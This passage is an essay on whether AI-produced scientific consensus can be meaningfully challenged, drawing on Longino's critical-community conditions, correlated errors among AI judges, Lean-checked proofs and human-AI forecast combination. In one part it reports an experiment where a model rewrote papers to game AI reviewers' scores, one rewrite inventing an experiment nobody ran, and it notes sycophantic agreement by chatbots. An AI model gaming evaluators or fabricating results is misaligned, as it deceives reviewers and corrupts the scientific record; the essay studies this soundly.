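- publicly known standards to which critics can appeal;
- tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning that any perspective may contribute at the outset, although people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

### Places to object, and whether objections change anything

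AI-led science would still have journals and conferences, so a laboratory could publish an objection to an AI-written paper as it would to any other. But many people will get scientific claims from private conversations with a chatbot. If a doctor asks about the gut drug and gets the receptor explanation, the laboratory cannot reply. A feedback button sends a complaint to the company, but nobody else can read it or build on it. A good test is whether the laboratory can attach its objection to the claim so that the next person who asks sees it.

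By 2002 Longino also wanted criticism to cover research in progress, because she regards observation and reasoning as social processes. In a human laboratory, a colleague might notice a poor choice of stain before anyone publishes the results. An AI agent may make hundreds of such choices overnight, and outsiders can criticise them only if its operators publish a record. Most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined had no published record of this kind.

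Researchers could test uptake directly by asking a model 100 times how the drug works, then asking again after the laboratory has published its objection and the developer has released a new version. They would also need to publicise a flawed objection to another claim and measure its effect in the same way. If the sound objection changed nothing and the new model gave no good reason for rejecting it, there would be no uptake. If both objections changed the answers equally, the model would probably be responding to publicity rather than reasons.

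A model's agreement during a single conversation is poor evidence of uptake. Chatbots often agree when a user pushes back, even if the user is wrong, and this usually doesn't affect what they tell anyone else. Revision is not enough evidence either, since Gao and Xiao's agents often revised their work after an AI reviewer's criticism, but in no clear direction.

Critics may also convince their colleagues without reaching anyone who can change the model. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Lee (2026) gives the example of the AI Scientist, an automated research system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers could rewrite its instructions to make its reviews more accurate, but they could not modify GPT-4o itself. Lee sees an opportunity in models with published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), because scientists can inspect and retrain them. Even then,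 somebody has to pay for the retraining and decide which criticisms it should reflect.

### Standards that critics can inspect

An author who wants to challenge a bad review needs to know what the reviewer was looking for. Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict whether a study would replicate (roughly, whether its result would hold up when other researchers repeated it). They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other scientists had tried to replicate and tested them on 317 more, mostly in psychology and economics. The models were right 65% to 78% of the time. In a separate pool of studies, markets in which researchers bet on the outcomes were right 52% of the time, and surveys of researchers were right 48% of the time.

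It is difficult to decide what counts as being right. Yang and colleagues used the replicating teams' own judgments, and the teams nearly always counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Some epidemiologists prefer to combine the data from both studies. Suppose 60% of patients recover on a new treatment and 50% on the old one in a study of 400 patients, and a second study of 60 patients finds the same rates. The second result is not statistically significant because the study is small, so the teams' criterion would count it as a failed replication. But the combined data support the treatment slightly more strongly than the original study did.

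This choice matters a great deal in the project that supplied the training data. The teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated. When the project's researchers combined the original and new data, 68% had a significant effect in the original direction. The two methods must give different results for at least 29 of every 100 studies.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless said that their models predicted "replicability" and could improve confidence in findings. Lee calls this "inference by false ascent", in which people redescribe a measure in more abstract terms, then use it for other purposes that those terms seem to cover. The journal impact factor, for instance, began as a guide for librarians choosing which journals to buy, but others later used it to judge individual papers and scientists.

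Each method would score well against its own definition of success, so a critic could not settle the matter just by asking which is more accurate. Lee thinks scientists should ask whether a tool is reliable for a particular purpose, though they may still disagree about that. Someone could reject the combined data because journals prefer significant results, which inflates the effects in original studies. Lee turns to Longino's conditions because people who share evidence and rules of inference can still reach different conclusions, and then need a way to criticise one another's choices.

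In practice, an author with a low score should be able to find out what the tool measures and for what purpose anyone has validated it, and to challenge either. Yang and colleagues meet the first condition, since they published their definition of success and Lee could criticise it. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot that rates papers for "rigour" can publish the instructions, but nobody may be able to say what the model treats as rigorous. Human reviewers also apply standards they never state, but an author is less likely to meet the same hidden standard at every journal.

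### Authority when one participant outperforms everyone

Longino's fourth condition seems hardest to apply to a system that is right more often than any person. If the receptor explanation comes from a system with an excellent record, it may seem reasonable to give its opinion more weight than the laboratory's. Longino can accept that, because she does not say that everyone is equally likely to be right, only that a good record does not exempt anyone from answering criticism. By the same rule, an AI system should lose standing, however accurate it is, if nobody can get a considered reply from it or the people who run it.

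The condition applies to perspectives, so running more copies of a model should not give its view more authority. This is easy to overlook when five systems agree and one laboratory doesn't. A community could test itself by collecting objections from leading AI systems and small laboratories, then comparing how many from each group get a substantive answer with and without names attached. If the small laboratories do much better without names, the community is judging objections by who made them.

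### Can an AI system belong to the community?

Members of Longino's communities answer one another, so it matters whether an AI system can do that or is only an instrument that members use. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that existing philosophy has no satisfactory account of AI systems. She starts from the widely held view that scientists must trust one another, because no member of a large collaboration can check everybody else's work. Trust here means more than reliance, because it can be betrayed. Someone who relies on a rope that breaks is only disappointed. Only someone who can take responsibility for their actions is suitable to trust.

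Instruments fit this view as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't understand how her microscope works trusts its makers. But Koskinen argues that many AI systems are so fast and complex that nobody, including their developers, can grasp how they reach their results. Nobody can therefore take fully informed responsibility for these systems, and scientists rely on them blindly. She calls them "quasi-agents" because scientists depend on them in a way they previously depended only on people.

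One of her examples is a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else it shows. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that is less absurd.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen requires too much understanding for responsibility. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old whose brain they don't understand. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, and Koskinen herself cites Longino's point that researchers cannot know all their background assumptions. If responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could trust a human scientist. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted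 procedures. He also worries that Koskinen's view would give AI companies an excuse to deny responsibility for their products.

Koskinen argued in May 2024 that scientists must be able to explain, on request, the basis on which they classified their data, and that a scientist who uses an opaque AI classifier cannot. She also thought that developers could be morally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results. In reply, Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, imagines a neuroradiologist diagnosing Alzheimer's disease who can point to the plaques on the scan, her training and her past accuracy, but can't give a complete account of what happened in her brain. Explanation tools can similarly highlight the features that influenced a classifier, and developers can check these features by altering them and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.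 Peters concludes that trust comes in degrees and that AI-based research may deserve somewhat less of it.

Peters seems right that complete understanding is too high a standard. But an explanation also matters for later judgements. If colleagues show the neuroradiologist that healthy people often have similar plaques, they can expect her to read the next scan differently. Peters concedes that the explanation tools he discusses do not let a system regulate its own behaviour in this way, and says that developers can make the changes instead. Uptake then matters again, because a critic has to reach a developer who is willing to act.

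Both philosophers also agree that a claim's opaque origin does no harm when other people can justify the claim independently. For example, an AI system can suggest a proof for a proof assistant to check or a hypothesis for a laboratory to test. The difficult cases are those where the system's output is itself the evidence, as in the simulations of the gut drug.

Koskinen and Peters were mostly discussing image classifiers and similar tools. A language model can also defend a claim and reply to objections, which makes it look more like a colleague. The reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer, but Peters would point out that this is true of people too. The more important difference may be that a model, unlike a scientist, has no standing of its own to lose when it loses an argument in public.

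Other philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Kelp and Simion argue that an AI system can itself be trustworthy. They explain trustworthiness in terms of obligations and don't require the system to be a person. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses when deciding whether to believe them, while remembering that this is only a model. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, look at the whole practice of building and using machine learning models, in which people still have many roles. That description is accurate for much current research, but it becomes less reassuring as people hand over more of those roles.

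For Longino's purposes, a scientific community may not need to decide whether AI systems are members. It can consider an AI system's objection on its merits, since a good argument does not depend on who made it. It can also require a named person or organisation to answer objections to the system's claims. This would fail if the named people signed whatever the system produced and had it write their replies.

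### Critics who don't deserve an answer

Longino's conditions may let in too many critics. If every perspective has an initial claim to be heard, scientists might have to spend their time answering cranks, incompetents and people who profit from prolonging a dispute.

Her reply relies partly on public standards. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, quotes her as saying that a community must attend only to criticisms that "affect the satisfaction of its goals". Critics also have duties. Duesberg was entitled to an answer when he first claimed that HIV was harmless, and the haemophilia study was a strong one. A critic who kept repeating his claim without addressing that study would lose equal standing, and scientists could ignore the repetition.

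This is a good answer to someone who repeats one bad argument. It works less well against someone who keeps producing new, respectable-looking arguments, since each may take an expert days to check. AI makes such arguments much easier to write, and people who want to delay action can exploit this. AI may also make them easier to answer, but then the majority would be using its own AI systems to decide which critics had failed to respond.

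That power can also exclude honest people. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that Longino's account relies on a form of political liberalism that she leaves mostly implicit. Any rule about who counts as a proper critic shuts some people out, and not all of them are insincere or incapable of reasoning. He mentions supporters of hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, who resented the preference for randomised trials, and the AIDS activists who fought for credibility with medical researchers in the 1980s. The AIDS activists eventually influenced how researchers ran trials. Longino's conditions don't provide a way to tell in advance which outsiders will turn out to be worth engaging with, though it is hard to see how any general rule could.

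The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that argument is as important as Longino thinks. In her view, a community can be rational even if its members are stubborn and biased, provided that their biases are suitably distributed and the community doesn't abandon a theory that explains something its rivals can't. This rule would also protect the laboratory's theory if the receptor explanation could not account for the mouse result. A funder could follow the rule by funding a few groups of agents to work on each theory, without asking them to debate. But somebody would still have to notice that the other theory could not explain the mouse result, which is difficult if nobody engages with that result.

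Lari finds a different problem in Longino's reply to the objection about bad critics. Longino wants people to be able to criticise a community's goals, but she also lets the community ignore criticism that doesn't serve those goals. Feminist economists, for example, argue that economics should study unpaid work at home, and mainstream economists could dismiss this as irrelevant to what they are trying to explain. Lari proposes separating ordinary scientific discussion from discussion about what a science is for. In the second kind, critics can appeal to the more general goals of science, and the community owes them a response.

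The same problem could arise unintentionally if developers train and grade research systems mainly on accurate predictions. Suppose the five systems predict very well which patients will recover on the gut drug. They could treat the mouse result as irrelevant because it doesn't improve the predictions, and by that standard they would be right. The laboratory would have to argue to the people who choose what the systems optimise that medicine also needs to know how the drug works, perhaps because chemists want to design a safer one. It would need a venue where those people had to reply.

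## Who could credibly challenge an AI consensus?

Requiring the operators of AI systems to answer their critics does little good if no critic has an objection worth answering. A credible challenger must be competent enough to find a real mistake and independent enough not to have made the same one. It also needs an audience and access to data and computing power. The laboratory with the mice is competent and independent, but it may be unable to rerun the simulations behind the receptor explanation, and most of its audience will ask an AI system what to make of its result.

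### Other AI systems

The cheapest way to challenge a consensus among five AI systems is to use a sixth. It has learned from the same literature, and it already has an audience because people ask such systems for advice. Its weakness is that it is not independent of the other five. Judges that tend to be wrong about the same things have correlated errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence by an amount that can be calculated with a standard formula.

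Suppose n judges each give a score equal to the truth plus an error, every error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average score has variance σ²/n if the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n if they are correlated. The correlated group is therefore as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For example, ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are as precise as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges.

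| Number of judges | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is ever worth more than two independent ones.

In the gut drug example, the agreement of five systems made the receptor explanation 1,024 times likelier than its rival if the systems were independent, and four times likelier if they made all the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be roughly ten times likelier, though the formula is only approximate for yes-or-no verdicts. The mouse result is ten times likelier if the laboratory is right, so it would then make the odds about even. If five more such systems endorsed the receptor, their combined agreement would make it less than 20 times likelier, up from ten. If a second laboratory independently repeated the mouse result,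 the odds would shift tenfold in the laboratory's favor.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI systems judging disputed scientific claims, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on simpler tasks. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Some of the excess may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, or because the answer key is wrong and models that gave the correct answer were marked wrong.

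Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors, but that the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel, Struber and colleagues found a similar trend that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. This weakens the case for a sixth system as a challenger, since the models competent enough to question the leading five may be the ones most likely to share their mistakes. But if AI systems usually err together, a well-supported objection from one of them deserves more attention, because shared training does not easily explain it.

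Peer review offers some evidence of how AI systems behave as critics. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. A detection company had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The average similarity in meaning between reviews of different papers was 0.486 among the AI reviews and 0.467 among the rest, a small but real difference.

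The gap was larger in a simulation in which the researchers had OpenAI and Anthropic models write new reviews of 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. The gap grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries do not fully explain it. However, they gave every AI reviewer the same instructions, which probably made the reviews more alike, and they concede that similar wording does not always mean similar opinions.

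The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores. In the formula, ρ is the correlation between reviewers' errors, so we can't use 0.49 for it. Two flawless reviewers would give identical scores, with a correlation of 1, even though they made no errors. Measuring the AI reviewers' errors would require knowing each paper's true quality, which nobody knows.

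The 0.15 correlation between AI and human scores is close to the correlation between human reviewers, which was only 0.14 on the same 60 papers and 0.18 across the conference. An AI reviewer therefore agreed with a human about as well as another human did. Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI scores did, but that test favours humans, because the people who made the decisions could read the human reviews, which outnumbered the AI ones.

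Their rewriting experiment is more worrying. They gave a model each paper and its AI review, and told it to improve the paper's score without any new experiments, for about 25 cents a paper. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were cosmetic, but one rewritten paper gained a section reporting an experiment that nobody had run. Good writing can sway human reviewers too, but an author who fools one won't necessarily fool the next. Here, the same rewrite raised scores from AI reviewers built on different companies' models.

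AI systems can still be useful critics. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at another AI conference, AAAI 2026, in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But participants thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. These faults are tolerable if someone checks each objection, so AI systems are more credible at raising objections than at judging them.

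### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker could challenge an AI consensus. People and AI systems write proofs as code in the proof assistant Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. These kernels are much closer to the independent judges in the formula than AI models are.

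The biggest test so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who can show whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), posted on 8 September, that an unreleased model had proved that it does not. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. Cook (2026) roughly estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people using older methods would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise it.

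OpenAI published the Lean code along with a 166-page paper. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains, anyone can run the code, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. But the Lean kernel verifies only the exact statement in the code, which allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The official problem permits such a force, though the proof leaves open what happens without one.

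The check does not cover the written paper either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), mathematicians compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the code often imposes stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. Their main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The code therefore cannot guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team, thinks the code probably contains a valid solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

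Other mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had gone about it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford accepted that the proof was technically correct but said people had struggled to learn anything from it. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, signed a statement complaining that AI companies and mathematicians had "misaligned goals". OpenAI set up an advisory group to help review and publish results, but gave it no say in how fast the company pursues them.

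In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company said that the others could contain errors. If a result has a Lean proof, a critic only has to check the statement, which may be a few lines long. Otherwise, somebody has to read the entire argument, and no field has enough readers to do that for hundreds of papers at once.

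Three further claims followed. One is a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, about the equations behind particle physics. Another is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spread, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with Claude. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a Navier–Stokes proof without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describe how far checking had got by late November 2026:

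| Claim | Who has checked it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Lean; mathematicians generally believe it | Clay's review, and a paper that matches the code |
| Navier–Stokes without one (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Nobody outside the team | A data file needed for a key step |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge) | Lean specialists, with several independent checkers | A written proof |
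| Yang–Mills, first half (OpenAI) | Lean, and five physicists chosen by OpenAI | The 1,147-page written proof |

The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution only after the work has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of code, which nobody will ever read in full. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day on four grounds (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted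 the proof. Someone who doubts the result now has to say which of these steps failed.

Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it outrageous that Alpöge released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who also cares most about understanding, defends him, arguing that work on the hypothesis can now begin. A proof-checking kernel cannot settle this dispute because it is about what mathematics is for.

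With a proof checker, a single dissenter can overturn a consensus. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, but in October OpenAI announced a disproof. If the proof checker Lean verifies it, it won't matter how many researchers or AI systems had learned to assume the opposite. But a checker can't help a dissenter who only suspects that an unproved claim is false, because someone first has to find a proof.

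### Specialists who use AI

Hansen's team of specialists noticed that the code differed from the paper, which a proof checker does not test for. They also reported that ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra, agreed with their concern. That is weak support, because chatbots often agree with their users, but other mathematicians can compare the lemma with the code themselves. OpenAI replied to the team.

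However, specialists may rely on tools made by the companies they criticise. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related equations for almost a year and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started its own project after hearing rumours of their progress. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions and got no answer.

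OpenAI said that no human or agent there had seen the pair's work before they published it. The company first said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Later it said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders cannot repeat the investigation. A researcher who plans to refute a company's AI system has a good reason not to draft the refutation in that company's software. She could use an open-weight model instead if she could afford to run one or had access to public computing power.

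Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest proprietary models. They want universities to stop competing at the technological frontier and become evaluators and curators of knowledge. That would suit universities' strengths, but evaluators need access to the evidence. OpenAI chose the five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills result, which gave them access that other specialists lacked. They checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, and acknowledged that they did not fully understand the written proof. Their competence is not in doubt, but without the published code, which lets others check their conclusion, readers would have had to trust judges picked by the company.

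Specialists who work without AI may also struggle to get attention for their work. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis with other mathematicians. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that they were still working through it after the Lean community had certified the rival proof. If his argument is right, it may teach them more than the rival proof's 17 million lines of code, but they have to spend time reading it, which nobody needed to do with the code.

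### Laboratories that can make new measurements

In most sciences, nobody can check a disputed claim by writing it in Lean. A formal proof could show that the simulation results for the gut drug follow from the simulations' assumptions, but not that the drug acts on only one target in a living animal.

Materials science has no proof checker to settle disputes over AI results. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used its GNoME system to predict crystals and considered about 380,000 of them promising enough to try making. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* reports that two scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, assessed a random sample of these and thought that many of the structures were simple adaptations of known materials. DeepMind replied that it had checked each structure for novelty, and that many useful materials come from swapping a single atom in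 a familiar one.

Both sides have a point, because their disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Mathematicians can settle a similar problem by agreeing on a formal statement before they run the proof checker. Chemists could agree on a definition of novelty, but they would still have to try to make the crystals to find out whether they exist and are useful.

Laboratories are well placed to challenge an AI consensus because their measurements do not come from the texts that trained the AI systems. Protein scientists have used this advantage since 1994 in a regular contest called CASP, in which experimentalists determine the shapes of proteins but withhold the results while competitors predict them. DeepMind's AlphaFold won over biologists largely by doing very well in the 2020 contest. Agreement among prediction programs could not have made up for a failure there. Such a contest needs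 a question with a measurable answer and laboratories willing to produce new answers, so it would be easier to organise for the shapes of proteins than for the causes of a chronic disease.

Laboratories can also lose their independence. If the team with the mice let one of the five systems choose the dose, discard outliers and analyse the data, the team might begin to make errors similar to those of the systems. Two laboratories can also share mistakes, for example if both buy mice from a supplier whose animals still have a working copy of the receptor gene. A second laboratory would therefore add more evidence by using a different method, such as blocking the receptor in ordinary mice with a chemical, than by copying the first experiment exactly.

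Despite these risks, laboratories are the most credible challengers in medicine, though also among the slowest.

### People affected by the result

Patients know whether a drug has stopped working and what side effects it has caused, even if they rarely know how it works. Much of this is never published, so patients can have evidence that an AI system lacks. In 2021, researchers who had long COVID published a survey of 3,762 patients in 56 countries. They recorded 203 symptoms, many of which lasted for months, although health authorities had at first told people with mild cases to expect recovery within weeks. People with lasting symptoms were more likely to answer the survey, and many respondents had never had a positive test, but it was still good evidence that the early advice had missed something.

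Patients can challenge claims about outcomes more easily than claims about mechanisms. A few hundred patients who keep careful records could cast doubt on a claim by the five systems that the gut drug has no lasting side effects, but they would need the laboratory's help to challenge a claim that it works through the receptor.

Journalists and politicians may also listen to patients when they would not listen to scientists. But patient organisations are not always independent. In 2017 McCoy and colleagues reported that at least 83% of 104 large American patient-advocacy organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Patient groups should therefore disclose their funders, whether they dispute or defend the receptor explanation.

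## Would human dissent still be worth hearing if AI were more accurate?

Specialists, laboratories and patients can challenge an AI consensus because AI systems make mistakes that some people can spot, but that advantage may not last. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, ask what people should do if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are at the core tasks of science. In that case, the laboratory with the mice would usually be wrong when it disagreed with the five AI systems.

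There are four reasons to listen to human dissenters even if AI is more accurate. Their mistakes might differ from the AI systems' mistakes, so combining the judgments could give a better answer than either alone. They might know something the systems don't. Their objections might stop people from accepting a true explanation without understanding it. And people may want to understand and direct science themselves, even if AI is better at it. As AI improves, some of these reasons weaken faster than others.

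### How a worse judge can help a better one

Suppose an AI system and a scientist each estimate how many days a drug takes off an illness, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the scientist's have a larger one, σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The most accurate weighted average gives the scientist's estimate a weight of

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

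This weight is positive only if ρ is less than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011), a paper on economic forecasts, includes a short proof.

If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the scientist's have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated, the best weighted average gives her estimate a weight of one fifth. The variance of the error then falls from 1 to 0.8, so she improves the answer even though her typical error is twice as large as the AI's. But if the correlation is 0.5, her estimate should get no weight. Whenever the AI is too high by some amount, she is too high by the same amount on average, so her estimate is equivalent to the AI's plus random noise and can't improve the answer.

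When the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the best weight on her estimate is negative. At 0.8 it is minus one third, which moves the AI's estimate away from hers, and the variance is again 0.8. Her errors tend to exaggerate the AI's, so the gap between the two estimates shows which way the AI has probably erred. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) note in *Too similar to combine?* that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which has its merits but is not optimal. Caution seems sensible because, if the true correlation were 0.5, using the weights for 0.8 would raise the variance to 1.33.

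The scientist's contribution shrinks quickly as the gap in skill grows:

| Scientist's standard deviation (AI's is 1) | Correlation at which she stops helping | Variance of the best average if errors are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The philosophy paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output alongside other reasons, not substitute it for their own judgment, even if the system is more accurate. Given the results above, that is good advice for a scientist whose errors are nearly independent of the AI's. But if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is 0.5 or more, adding her own opinion in the ordinary way makes the answer worse.

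She would rarely know which situation she was in. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, reports that correlations between forecasters' errors are hard to estimate, and that combinations which ignored them often did better than those which tried to account for them. In this example, ignoring the correlation means always giving the scientist a weight of one fifth, which helps if the true correlation is below about 0.31 and hurts if it is above. Economic forecasters can at least compare their past predictions with what happened. Researchers in a medical field may settle only a few disputes about mechanisms in a decade, so they would have little data for estimating the correlation.

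### Do people make different mistakes?

AI systems learn from texts that people wrote, so people and models may share errors such as Palmer's about ulcers.

People's errors seem to be somewhat less correlated with AI models' errors than the models' errors are with one another. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, while those of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

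However, the researchers chose tasks on which models did badly, so the study did not test people against a much better judge. Their correlation is also based on whether answers were right or wrong, while the formula concerns the sizes of errors. As a rough illustration, if 0.41 applied to the scientist whose errors were twice as large as the AI's, consulting her would reduce the variance by only 1%.

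How much human and AI errors overlap also depends on the task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.963 on a general forecasting test, but only 0.216 when they predicted the results of 43 social science experiments. The higher figure probably reflects systematic misjudgments that people and GPT-5 shared, since adjusting the human forecasts for such tendencies cut their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. The formula applies to forecasts already corrected for such errors, so neither figure can go straight into it. Still, the dispute over the gut drug is closer to predicting an experiment, where people's errors were much less like the model's.

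Byun and Wilder also consider a person who doesn't know how closely an AI's predictions track the truth. They prove that she can be sure of benefiting from the predictions if they are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with her own. If the correlation is positive, the AI has to be proportionately more accurate, or the person proportionately less accurate. The same mathematics applies to a community that trusts its AI systems and doesn't know how good its dissenters are. Such a community could rationally ignore dissenters who would have helped.

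People can also lose their independence by using AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups without help correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When a version of Sonnet offered participants three possible answers, that share fell to 20.6%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. This comparison between conditions was not a clean experiment, but it gives laboratories a reason to write down their own conclusions before they consult an AI system. Otherwise they may never notice an objection they would have raised on their own.

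### What nobody wrote down

Even an AI system that reasoned much better than every scientist could miss evidence that only a few laboratories had. There would still be a reason to hear dissenters, because they might know something it didn't.

Published papers leave out some of what researchers know. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. Some published recipes regularly produce unwanted by-products that the papers don't mention. Some measurements of how well a material conducts reflect the shape of the sample. Several groups may have tested a whole family of materials and dropped it without publishing a negative result. Experienced researchers also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't fully put into words, such as a sense that a curve has the wrong shape. Even King, who wants to automate science, thinks human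 scientists still have better tacit understanding of experiments and are better at identifying important questions.

This is a reason to hear the dissenter's evidence, but not necessarily to accept her conclusion. If the laboratory with the mice shared its unpublished records, a more accurate AI would by assumption interpret them better than the laboratory could. But the AI would also have to take them into account, which current systems often fail to do. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the run records and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. A future system could be more accurate than people on average and still have this weakness, so developers should test for it separately.

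Tacit knowledge is harder to share, but other people can still test it. Suppose a technician thinks that some of 50 planned syntheses will fail but can't explain why. She and the AI system could each record their predictions before the laboratory runs all 50. If she did better than the system on the syntheses they disagreed about, her next hunch would be worth testing.

People may not always know more than AI systems about what fails in the laboratory. Bisht and colleagues propose videos of laboratory work with comments by experienced researchers, and a public repository where AI systems would register every hypothesis before testing it. Registration would be easier to enforce for AI systems than for people because software could do it automatically. If robots ran most experiments and recorded every failure, AI systems might have far more information than any person about what doesn't work.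 Human dissenters would then need access to those records. They would also have less tacit knowledge to offer if fewer of them did experiments by hand.

### Dead dogma

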